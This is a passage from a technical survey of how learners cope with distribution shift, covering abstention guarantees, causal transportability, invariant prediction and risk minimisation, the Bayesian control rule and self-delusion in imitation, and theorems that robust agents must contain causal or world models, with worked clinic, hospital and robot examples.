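The obvious objection to the certification view is that declining to answer can be harmful or impossible. Goel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car caught in a blizzard could pull over, but their guarantee does not account for any harm after the car stops. An aircraft autopilot can't pull over, and an unstable plant diverges once its controller stops acting.

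Designers can choose how many refusals to accept. In the threshold problem with inserted inputs and an unknown distribution, Blanchard and colleagues show that allowing about 10 mistakes in 10,000 rounds means about 1,000 needless abstentions, while allowing about 1,000 mistakes reduces these to about 10, ignoring constants. The same tradeoff is possible when the learner never sees the labels of the inputs it declines. But the model doesn't penalize abstentions on inserted inputs, which makes sense only if nobody needs an answer to them. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next. If it abstains, it waits for the answer and loses a little time.

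Refusals can also serve as warnings. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a cluster of rejected lung scans could have alerted doctors to a new disease, even if late. But they caution that refusals may fall mostly on one group of people, as could happen with a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned faces. In such cases they recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

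A system that must keep acting can decline only by handing control to something else, such as a human operator or a fixed robust controller. A guarantee for the whole system then also requires proving that this fallback can recover from any state in which the learner might hand over control.

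## The causal view: treat change as intervention on causes

Researchers who take the causal view look for the part of the data-generating process that has changed, rather than comparing whole distributions before and after the shift, as in the statistical and certification views. Usually only a few parts change at once. For example, a new clinic may have sicker patients, but a drug probably acts on a severe case there much as it does elsewhere. If the changed parts are known, a learner can re-estimate them and reuse the rest, however large the shift.

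Suppose the share of severe patients rises from 50% at the first clinic to 80% at a new one. The total variation distance between the two patient populations is 0.3. At the first clinic, treatment A would cure 70% of patients if everyone got it, so the simple statistical bound allows any cure rate from 40% to 100% at the new one. If only the mix of patients has changed, and the learner is given that fact, it can calculate the new rate exactly.

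### One factor for each mechanism

A causal model splits a joint distribution into one factor for each variable, which gives the variable's probabilities for each setting of its direct causes:

p(x₁, …, x_d) = Πⱼ p(xⱼ | direct causes of xⱼ).

For the clinic, the factors are p(severity), p(treatment | severity) and p(cured | severity, treatment). *Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) describes a shift as an intervention that replaces some of these factors and leaves the others unchanged. The move to the new clinic replaces only p(severity).

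Quantities that are not causal factors can change even when nobody has intervened on them directly. If doctors at the new clinic prescribe as before, the share of patients on A rises from 50% to 68%, and the cure rate among those patients falls from 58% to 52%. The importance weights from the statistical view also become simpler, because every unchanged factor cancels. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for severe patients and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for mild ones, however many other variables the files contain.

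The idea that causal relations still hold when other parts of a system change goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Thams acknowledges that this is only an assumption, but finds it plausible that causal effects are at least more stable than confounding.

### Transporting an effect to a new clinic

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, consider a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the effect within each age group z is the same in both cities, then

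P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where the star marks the target population. The trial supplies the effects within groups, and a survey of New York supplies the group shares.

At the new clinic, A would therefore cure 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of patients, and B would cure 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%. The new clinic can calculate these rates by counting its severe patients, without trying either treatment. The raw cure rate for A at the first clinic was also 58%, but only because 80% of the patients who got A there were severe.

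Pearl and Bareinboim express the assumptions behind such formulas in a selection diagram. This is a causal graph with extra nodes, labelled S, that point to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. If a variable has no arrow from S, its mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. In the clinic example, S points to severity but not to the outcome. The formula holds for a set of pre-treatment variables if, after all arrows into the treatment are deleted, those variables and the treatment together block every path from S to the outcome. Differences in how doctors prescribe do not matter here, because do(x) overrides their choices.

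A learner cannot determine which formula to use from statistics alone. Suppose the first clinic's trial recorded whether patients came by ambulance instead of how ill they were. Ambulances brought 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. A cured 58% of ambulance arrivals and 82% of the others. At the new clinic, 68% of patients come by ambulance. If this is because 80% of the clinic's patients are severe, A will cure 58%. If the two clinics have equally ill patients and ambulances are simply easier to get at the new one, A will cure 70%. Reweighting by ambulance use gives 66%, which is wrong in both cases.

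Some changes make transport impossible. Suppose a third clinic faces a new strain of the disease, so that S also points to the outcome, and keeps no record of severity. Its raw cure rates are the same as the first clinic's, 58% for A and 72% for B, but without data on severity, either treatment could be better. The first clinic's trial cannot determine which, because the new strain may have changed the cure rates that the trial measured. If the third clinic had recorded severity, and nothing else affected both treatment and recovery, its own records would be enough to identify the better treatment.

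*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a procedure that, for any selection diagram, either finds a formula for transporting the results or shows that none exists without further assumptions.

### Intervals where no formula exists

A learner may still be able to bound an effect that it can't calculate. Suppose the new strain changes the cure rates within each severity group by at most 5 percentage points, and 80% of patients are severe. Then A cures between 53% and 63% of patients and B between 43% and 53%, so A is at least as good. If the bound is 10 points, the intervals overlap and don't establish which is better.

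Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) develop intervals of this kind in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*. Causal abstraction research usually studies maps between models that describe one system at different levels of detail. Felekis and colleagues use a special case in which source and target have the same variables, graph and level of detail, and differ only in a known set of mechanisms. They learn a single map from the source model to the target model that minimises the worst error over all targets within a set distance, then turn the remaining error into an interval for each effect.

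Their method also works without target data. If the share of severe patients could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, A cures 54% to 66% and B cures 44% to 56%. These intervals overlap, but A is 10 points better at every possible share, so a learner should compare the treatments separately for each possible target. Similar causal bounds can let a learner skip actions that cannot be the best.

In tests on synthetic data and one ecological data set, the intervals contained the true effect whenever the user allowed for a large enough shift. The user has to choose how large a shift to allow for, as in distributionally robust optimisation.

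### Finding stable predictors without a graph

So far the learner has known the graph. Now suppose it predicts how long patients stay in hospital, Y, from a severity score, X, and the room charge on their bill, Z. Severity affects the length of the stay, and the stay determines the charge. Measure everything as a difference from its average, and let

Y = X + noise, Z = γY + noise,

where γ is the hospital's daily rate and X and both noise terms have variance 1. At a hospital where γ = 1, the best predictor is (X + Z)/2. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for severity alone. At a hospital where γ = 4, the same predictor's error is 3.5, while severity alone still gives 1.

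Invariant causal prediction can find the stable predictor from data. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with data from several environments, such as hospitals. For every subset of the predictors, they test whether the outcome depends on that subset in the same way in every environment, with the same noise distribution. They keep only the predictors that appear in every subset that passes.

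Suppose the first of two hospitals has γ = 1 and severity with variance 1, and the second has γ = 2 and severity with variance 4.

| Predictors in the subset | First hospital | Second hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of stays 2 | variance of stays 5 | fails |
| Severity | slope 1 | slope 1 | passes |
| Room charge | slope 0.67 | slope 0.48 | fails |
| Both | slopes 0.5 and 0.5 | slopes 0.2 and 0.4 | fails |

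The method returns severity. If severity had varied equally at both hospitals, the empty subset would have passed too, so the method would have returned nothing.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every predictor the method returns is a direct cause of the outcome. This is because the full set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the method returns nothing outside that set. The guarantee holds for any number of environments, but with only one, the method always returns no predictors, apart from test errors. The guarantee requires that the environments never change the outcome's own mechanism and, in its basic form, that there are no hidden confounders. With 20 predictors, there are about a million subsets to test.

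In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), Bühlmann warns that the method may often be conservative and miss real causes. He adds that in a linear model, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over all changes to the predictors, however strong, that leave the outcome's mechanism unchanged. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Nicolai Meinshausen showed that this solution is unique if the changes include interventions of any strength on all variables except the outcome.

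*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for any invariant set of predictors. In the hospital example, predicting from severity alone gives an error of 1 at every hospital. An adversary can pick a hospital where the room charge is pure noise, and no predictor can have an error below 1 there, so severity alone has the lowest worst-case error.

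Ignoring the bill provides this protection but doubles the error at the first hospital. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that in a model of this form the invariant predictor also has the lower average error if γ varies enough between hospitals. They stress that the learner cannot use its training data to test whether the relation will hold at the next hospital. When several subsets are invariant, *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) recommends estimating the worst-case error of each and choosing the subset with the lowest.

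### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction works on variables that somebody has already defined, but an image classifier receives only pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed learning the variables too. The learner has a representation Φ, which turns raw inputs into features, and a classifier w, which predicts from the features. With Rᵉ as the expected loss in environment e, *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) writes the method as

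minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being a best classifier for Φ in every training environment e.

For the two hospitals, the room charge fails as a feature because its best slope differs between them, and severity succeeds.

However, a representation can combine features so that their changes cancel. Suppose the hospitals also charge for meals. The first charges 1 a day for the room and 2 for meals, and the second charges 2 and 1. The total is 3 a day at both, so a predictor that uses severity and the total bill meets the constraint. If the meal charge has the same noise as the room charge, this predictor's error is 0.18, and the method selects it over severity alone. At a third hospital that charges 4 for each, where severity has variance 1, the error is 3.4. Invariant causal prediction avoids this failure because it never adds predictors together before testing them.

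*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that this happens generally in a linear classification model. Unless there are more training environments than unstable features, some representation that uses those features meets the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. When there are more environments than unstable features, every solution generalises. But an image could contain thousands of unstable features, and few data sets come from thousands of environments. For nonlinear representations, the paper proves that a predictor trained with this method can behave like an ordinarily trained one when tested on data far from the training environments.

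The original paper acknowledged part of this. Its theorem for the linear case needs a number of environments proportional to the number of parameters in the representation, and it has no theorem for the nonlinear case, though two environments were often enough in its experiments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems, and then do worse than ordinary training. They also call this version extremely fragile to sampling error.

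Researchers still use the principle. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) builds on it to edit models that handle both images and text. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) proves that a generator trained with an invariance penalty approaches the best invariant generator in its class. But the theorem assumes that the penalty picks out a causal invariance, an assumption that fails in the hospital example.

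Another approach uses knowledge of which variable an intervention changed. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, trained a network to recognise two binary variables, A and B, from 40,000 data points. In 400 of these a coin toss set B, and in the rest B copied A. The network recognised A 99.97% of the time in ordinary data but 58.56% of the time when a coin toss set B. Always guessing the more common value of A would score about 60%. The network had used B as a shortcut because B was easier to recognise. Giving the 400 points as much weight as the rest raised the score to 68.65%. Their method also penalises the network if its features for A and B are statistically dependent in the interventional data. It improved robustness on synthetic data, faces and text, but it requires knowledge of where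 the intervention took place.

### Planning when the shift is unknown

A system may have to work out which mechanism has changed while it is already acting. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a delivery rover built for a city with mild weather and then sent somewhere with different friction and visibility. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that acts repeatedly but sees only part of the environment's state. The agent therefore keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

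In a causal POMDP, the probability of the next state is a product of one factor for each state variable, and a shift changes some of these factors. If the rover knows the shift, it can replace the changed factors and plan as usual. If it doesn't, it keeps a joint belief over states and shifts and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the road has become icy with probability p. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −20 on ice, while driving slowly earns 2 on either. The expected reward for driving fast is 10 − 30p, so the rover should drive fast as long as p is below about 0.27. Say p starts at 0.2, and the wheels slip 80% of the time on ice and 10% of the time on a dry road. After one slip, p rises to 0.67 and the rover should slow down.

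The best reward is a piecewise linear and convex function of p, and standard POMDP planners rely on this shape. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that it holds for any finite number of steps when the belief also covers unknown shifts, so the same planners still apply. They support the framework with proofs but no experiments, and the number of linear pieces can grow very fast with the number of steps. The rover also needs the causal model and a list of possible shifts in advance.

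### Unknown graphs and awkward shifts

Hardly anyone knows the full causal graph of a hospital, let alone which of its mechanisms will differ elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than a causal graph of one population, but they argue that anyone who applies a result elsewhere relies on such judgements, and that a diagram lets others criticise those judgements. Data can contradict some wrong graphs, though not all of them, as the ambulance example shows. A learner may need a causal model whether or not its designers want one, because Richens and Everitt prove that agents robust to enough shifts must have learned one.

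Methods that use several environments don't require a causal graph, but hidden confounders or interventions on the outcome can break the invariance they rely on. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) compares several kinds of invariance in linear models. With hidden confounders, the outcome's distribution given its causes may differ between environments, but the gradient of the loss at the causal coefficients stays the same if nobody intervenes on the outcome. If somebody does, the gradient stays the same only under further conditions. The paper's method uses gradients to protect against moderate interventions, which makes it less conservative than methods that prepare for arbitrarily strong ones.

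New variables are harder to handle. If the new clinic introduces a treatment C, a modeller can add C to the graph as an option the first clinic never used. The graph is then correct, but the old data contain no information about C's effects.

Selection bias changes which cases enter the data, while every mechanism in the clinic stays the same. Suppose the clinic loses half the files of patients who were not cured. Among severe patients on A, the recorded cure rate rises from 50% to 67%, and the transport formula would carry this error to the new clinic. Pearl and Bareinboim set this problem aside, but Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Pearl treated it in separate work. A graph can include a node for whether a file survives, but correcting the bias depends on knowing how the files were lost. If the clinic knows it lost half the files of uncured patients, it can count each remaining one twice and recover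 the 50%. If it doesn't know how many it lost, the true rate could be anything up to 67%.

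## The Bayesian view: average over possible environments

The rover in the causal view kept a probability for each possible shift and revised it whenever its wheels slipped. The Bayesian view treats everything the learner doesn't know this way. The designer lists the possible environments and gives each a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts probability toward the environments that made those data likely, and the learner's predictions change accordingly. The learner adapts through this inference alone, so the designer doesn't have to choose a step size or decide when the learner should adapt.

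The usual measure of success is log loss, which is −log₂ p when the learner gave probability p to what then happened. If the prior is right, no other forecaster has a lower log loss on average.

### Three bits for eight environments

A stronger guarantee holds for every single sequence of data. Let P(m) be the prior probability of environment m, and Pₘ(x) the probability that m gives to the whole sequence x. The learner's forecasts together give x the probability Σₘ P(m)Pₘ(x). This sum has no negative terms, so dropping all of them except the one for the true environment m* can only make it smaller:

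Σₘ P(m)Pₘ(x) ≥ P(m*)Pₘ*(x).

The log losses of the separate rounds add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence. Taking −log₂ of both sides therefore gives

log loss of the learner ≤ log loss of m* + log₂(1/P(m*)).

With eight equally likely environments, the learner's total loss is at most 3 bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the true environment from the start, however many rounds the run lasts. Even if the true environment has a prior weight of only one in a million, the extra loss is at most 20 bits.

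The list can also include environments that switch. For two environments and 10,000 rounds with at most one switch, equal weights on all 20,000 schedules give a bound of 14.3 bits. Assuming that the environment switches with some probability s in every round is easier, and leads to an update much like fixed share. The bound for a sequence with one switch is then 15.7 bits if s is 1 in 10,000, but 153 bits if s is 1 in 100. When s is too high, the bound is larger because the learner keeps moving too much weight away from an environment that hasn't changed.

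### Why a learner's own actions are not evidence

In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) try to extend this method to learners that act. They describe an agent as a probability distribution over actions and observations together. For each environment m on the list, the designer already has an agent Pₘ that predicts m correctly and acts well in it. The task is to build one agent P that stays as close as possible to Pₘ, whichever m is the actual environment.

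They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the average extra log loss from forecasting q when the data follow p. Let h be the history so far and wₘ(h) the weight of environment m after it. The part of the average divergence that depends on P's next action a is

−Σₐ [Σₘ wₘ(h)Pₘ(a | h)] log₂ P(a | h).

An expression of the form −Σ p log q is smallest when q equals p, so the best agent chooses each action with the probability in the square brackets. The same argument applies to its predictions of observations.

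Ordinary conditioning calculates the weights by multiplying the prior by the probability of everything in the history, including the agent's own actions. Ortega and Braun compare this to a statistician who fits a model, draws simulated data from it and then counts those data as new evidence. The simulated data only reflect what she already believed, but if the source she is studying reacts to them, its reaction is real evidence.

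An agent sets its own actions, so they have to enter the calculation as interventions. This gives the Bayesian control rule:

P(a | h) = Σₘ vₘ(h)Pₘ(a | h), where vₘ(h) is proportional to P(m) × Πₜ Pₘ(oₜ | earlier history, aₜ).

Past actions still matter, because each observation oₜ depends on the action aₜ before it. But the probability that Pₘ would have chosen aₜ no longer appears.

Ortega and Braun tested both kinds of weight in a simulation with two environments. The agent for environment 1 picks action 1 with probability 90% and expects observation 1 with probability 60%, and the agent for environment 0 has these probabilities reversed. When the combined agent counted its own actions as evidence, it sometimes settled permanently on the wrong environment, because picking action 1 multiplied the odds of environment 1 by 9, while observation 0 divided them by only 1.5. With the control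 rule, it always found the right environment.

### Thompson sampling and convergence

An agent can follow the control rule without calculating the sum. It draws one environment at random according to the weights and acts as if that environment were the true one. This is Thompson sampling, a long-established method for choosing among uncertain options.

Suppose treatment A has cured both patients who got it, and treatment B has failed with its only patient. If all cure rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that B is better is now 10%. Thompson sampling therefore gives B to the next patient with probability 10%, and this probability falls if B keeps failing.

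Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, tested the control rule on simulated ten-lever slot machines, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. It earned less early on than Gittins indices, a method that plans ahead for the value of information, but eventually did as well. Calculating the indices took several hours, whereas the control rule needed no advance calculation. A simpler strategy, which usually pulled the lever that looked best and occasionally a random one, found the best lever only 60% of the time.

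The early shortfall occurs because the control rule is not the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward under the prior. If only one more patient will need treatment, the Bayes-optimal choice is A, since no later patient will benefit from learning about B. Thompson sampling still gives B with probability 10%.

Ortega and Braun prove in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) that the rule's action probabilities approach those of the right agent if the list is finite and meets two conditions. The first, boundedness, requires that, with high probability, the evidence against each wrong environment stays within a fixed distance of its average. The true environment then always keeps some minimum weight, so the learner continues to try the actions that suit that environment.

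The second condition, consistency, requires that if two environments look identical while the right agent is acting, the agents designed for them eventually act alike. Suppose two environments differ only in a tunnel that neither agent uses, but one environment's agent takes the coast road and the other's takes the main road. The learner would never find out which environment it was in and could alternate between the roads forever.

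The theorem's boundedness condition excludes even ordinary coin tosses. In the simulation with two environments, the log odds in favour of the right one average about 810 after 10,000 observations, with random variation of about 40. This variation grows as √t, so it eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The rule still converges because the average grows faster, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

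### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger of treating actions as evidence with a small game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include how the expert knew.

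As a predictor, the model works perfectly. When it sees the expert choose box 1, it infers that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert chose 1) = (½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

Now the model has to choose for itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain of finding the prize, and it would have become equally certain after picking box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, the choice says nothing about the prize:

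P(prize in 1 | do(choose 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½.

When the box is opened and contains a frog, the model that treated its choice as an intervention infers that the prize is in box 2. The deluded model had assigned zero probability to a frog, so updating with Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

The location of the prize is a confounder, as severity was in the clinic. If the model were given the location, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer.

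The problem persists when the expert's choices and the payouts are noisy. In a second example, the expert picks the best of five slot machines 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out with probability 75% and the others with probability 25%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The deluded imitator, which counted its own choices as evidence, settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions ended on the best machine every time. Three runs prove little, but the probabilities explain the deluded imitator's error. Each time it chooses a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, against any other, by 6, and a failure to pay divides those odds by only 3. A losing choice therefore doubles its odds that it chose the best machine.

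### Models trained on other people's behaviour

The same problem can affect any model that learns to predict people's behaviour and then acts on its predictions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a chatbot that says a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and later returns to cheeseburgers. People who write down a menu have usually read it. If the chatbot treats its own sentence as though such a person wrote it, it wrongly counts the sentence as evidence that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals the hidden facts, and large when the conversation is ambiguous and the model can't gather more data.

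Their remedy is to train the model on histories that contain its own actions. At each step the model acts, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. The model learns to adapt within its context while treating its past actions as interventions, but this requires an expert during training. Recordings alone are not enough in general. Once the model departs from a recording, nobody knows what would have happened next, and a different recording that begins with the model's action may come from a situation with different hidden facts.

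Later work places this problem within imitation learning. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the gap between the observational distribution of an expert's demonstrations and the interventional distribution that the imitator produces by acting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that sees its own dashboard. When the brake light is on, the driver tends to brake in the next moment too, so the car may learn to brake because the light is on.

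Language models tend to repeat errors in their context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, and replaced their earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the set contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

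That fix seems to be incomplete on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong draft solutions and asked them to check the drafts before answering. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 stayed at about 88%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also fell when it repeatedly revised its own answers.

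These results resemble self-delusion but don't establish it. In most of Cheng and colleagues' tests, the drafts came from other models, and copying a pattern in the context would explain the errors equally well. Neither experiment varied a fact known to the people who produced the training data but not to the model.

To treat its own words as interventions, a model must distinguish them from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants can do this. The entropy of their predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. A base model, trained only to predict text, showed almost no difference between its own text and that of other models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether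 the model had meant to say it. When they also inserted an internal representation of the word into the model's earlier activity, the model claimed that it had.

A model can recognise its own words and still treat them as evidence. A model deluded in this way would also become more confident after reading its own text, so the drop in entropy doesn't show which kind of update these models make.

### When the true environment is not on the list

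Ortega and Braun acknowledge that the designer must supply the list of environments, the prior and a good policy for each environment, and that finding these policies is often intractable. A more basic objection is that the true environment may be missing from the list. Suppose a road is blocked half the time, but the learner's list contains only the probabilities 20% and 90%. The divergence from the truth is 0.32 bits an hour for 20% and 0.74 for 90%. After 100 hours, the odds in favour of 20% are typically above a trillion to one. The learner is then almost certain that the probability is 20%, which is false, and it keeps losing 0.32 bits an hour relative to the truth however much data it sees.

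The bound for prediction still holds here, because its proof does not assume that the data came from m*. With two equally likely entries, the learner still loses at most 1 bit more than the better of them. Online learning gives the same kind of guarantee, which is relative to the best entry on the list. If every entry predicts badly, the learner can meet the bound and still predict badly.

A learner that acts has no such protection. Suppose treatment A really cures 60% of patients and B cures 90%. The learner's list contains two environments. B cures 50% in both, while A cures 60% in the first and 30% in the second. Results from B therefore can't separate them, and results from A favour the first, so Thompson sampling ends up giving A to nearly everybody. It predicts those patients' cure rate correctly, but that rate is 30 percentage points below what B would achieve.

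One reply is to replace the single prior with a set of priors and to limit the regret against the worst of them. For the road, the set can contain every prior over a constant probability of blockage. A learner that starts with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely gives a particular sequence of T hours, k of them blocked, the probability 1/((T + 1)C), where C is the number of sequences with k blocked hours. A constant forecast gives all C of these sequences the same probability, which can't exceed 1/C. No prior over constant forecasts can do better than the best constant forecast, so for every sequence

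regret against any prior in the set ≤ log₂(T + 1).

For 10,000 hours that is 13.3 bits, and the bound holds however the blockages arise. But the comparison is still with constant forecasts, so the bound would be of little use after a landslide.

A set of priors helps with decisions only if its members broadly agree. For the clinic's first children, A is 40 percentage points better in one possible world and 40 points worse in the other. If every prior in the set gives the first world a probability of at least 60%, always choosing A has an expected shortfall of at most 16 points. If the set also includes a prior that gives the two worlds even odds, the best possible guarantee is an expected shortfall of at most 20 points, the same as without any prior.

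## Whether an adaptive system must have a causal model

In the causal view, a learner adapts well because it represents which mechanisms have changed and which have not. Most learners in the other views have no such representation. Online gradient descent only follows the gradients of the losses, and a robust controller applies one fixed rule to a range of plants. Rodney Brooks defended this kind of design in his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and reacting alone. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) concede that later systems have largely supported his view, since many now handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model.

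Transportability theory cannot show whether an adaptive system must have a causal model, because it assumes that everything the learner knows takes the form of a causal graph. Richens and Everitt point out that neural networks exploit many other regularities, which might be enough for good decisions. In their 2024 theorems, they therefore assume only that an agent performs well after many different shifts, and nothing about how it works or what data it learned from. They prove that a causal model can be recovered from such an agent's decisions.

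### What the 2024 theorems assume and prove

The agent makes a single decision, possibly after seeing some of the environment's variables, and a known utility function scores the result. The decision must not affect any variable that in turn affects the score. Classifying an image meets this condition, but steering a car does not. The best decision must also depend on the probabilities in the environment, or the agent could ignore them.

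The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable. Such a rule can fix the variable at one value, add a constant to it or swap two of its values. The shifts can also be random mixtures of these interventions, such as forcing X to 1 with probability q. Richens and Everitt exclude rules like "make Y depend on X" because these would create a causal loop if Y already caused X, so defining them would require knowing the graph.

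The agent knows which shift σ has occurred and chooses a policy π_σ for it. Its regret must be small after every shift:

E[U; best policy for σ] − E[U; π_σ] ≤ δ for all σ,

where U is the utility. If δ is zero, the policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables that the agent never sees. If δ is small but positive, they determine an approximate model, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The approximate graph may lack some weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

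Conversely, anyone with the full causal model can calculate the best policy for any shift and any utility function of the model's variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

The theorems hold for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if the parameters are drawn from a smooth distribution. In one exception, X changes only the spread of Y, and the utility depends only on Y's average. X then never affects the best decision, so no decision can reveal X's influence on Y.

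### Reading a probability from a guess

Suppose an agent has to guess a binary variable X, which equals 1 with probability p. An observer knows that p is below one half but not what it is. The agent scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If X is forced to 1 with probability q, and the agent knows q, then

P(X = 1) = q + (1 − q)p.

The agent should guess 0 while this is below one half and 1 when it is above. The observer raises q from zero and notes where the guess flips. At that point the two guesses are equally good, so

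p = (½ − q)/(1 − q).

A flip at q = 0.375 gives p = 0.125/0.625 = 0.2. The agent never reported this probability and may not have stored it anywhere, but it needed equivalent information to flip at the right point.

If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.1, it can flip at any P(X = 1) between 0.45 and 0.55, because the worse guess has regret |2P(X = 1) − 1|. A flip at q = 0.375 then shows only that p is between 0.12 and 0.28.

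A single variable has no causal structure, but the same method can find which of two variables causes the other. In a hypothetical colony of laboratory mice, a quarter carry a certain gut bacterium. Gut inflammation affects 80% of the carriers and 20% of the other mice, or 35% of the colony. The bacterium might cause the inflammation, or the inflammation might help the bacterium grow, and the records fit both theories equally well.

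A program has to guess whether a mouse is inflamed, knowing only what the laboratory has done to the colony. If the laboratory gives the bacterium to every mouse, 80% will be inflamed under the first theory and 35% under the second. The program should guess "inflamed" if the first theory is true and "healthy" if the second is. A program that makes the same guess under both theories will be at least 30 percentage points less accurate than the best guess under one of them.

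An observer who sees only the program's guesses can also recover the rates. Suppose the laboratory clears the bacterium from all the mice and then induces inflammation in a randomly chosen share q. If the bacterium is the cause, clearing it leaves 20% of the mice inflamed, and a program with no regret switches its guess to "inflamed" at q = 0.375. If the inflammation comes first, clearing the bacterium leaves the rate at 35%, and the program switches at q = 0.23.

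Richens and Everitt's general proof applies this method repeatedly, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility. It uses the probabilities recovered for those variables to work out the probabilities of their causes, and so on back through the graph.

They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables and a random causal direction between them. Whenever the worse of two decisions was within the regret bound, the simulated agent chose between them at random. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the method still found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Real environments have far more variables, and using the method requires knowing which variables exist, what the utility function is and how the agent responds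 to each intervention.

### Agents that pursue long goals

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that act on their environment over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. It has to achieve many different goals rather than cope with shifts. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

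An observer can recover the environment's probabilities by offering the agent pairs of goals. Suppose a delivery robot calls a lift whose door opens 30% of the time. The observer asks it to call the lift 100 times and have the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot shows which goal it has chosen by its first move, such as left or right. It cannot influence the door, so it should choose the likelier result. "More than 29" has a 54% chance when r is 29, and "at most 30" has a 55% chance when r is 30. An ideal robot therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" at r = 30, and the observer estimates the probability as 30/100.

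A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 may choose the less likely goal, as long as its chance is at least 80% of the other's. It may therefore switch at 29, 30 or 31, which still gives a good estimate. The theorem's general bound is looser. For a true probability P and goals with up to n sub-goals,

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For each call, the robot has to return to the lift and then get the required result, so a hundred calls make about 200 sub-goals and the bound is 0.05. The bound is the same for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one if its goals are eight times as long. Competence at very long goals therefore implies an accurate model, even if the agent usually fails.

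Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in a thousand calls, the bound for the robot with a failure rate of 0.2 would be 0.0035, more than three times the probability of the door opening. The robot might contain no information about such an event and still satisfy the theorem's conditions.

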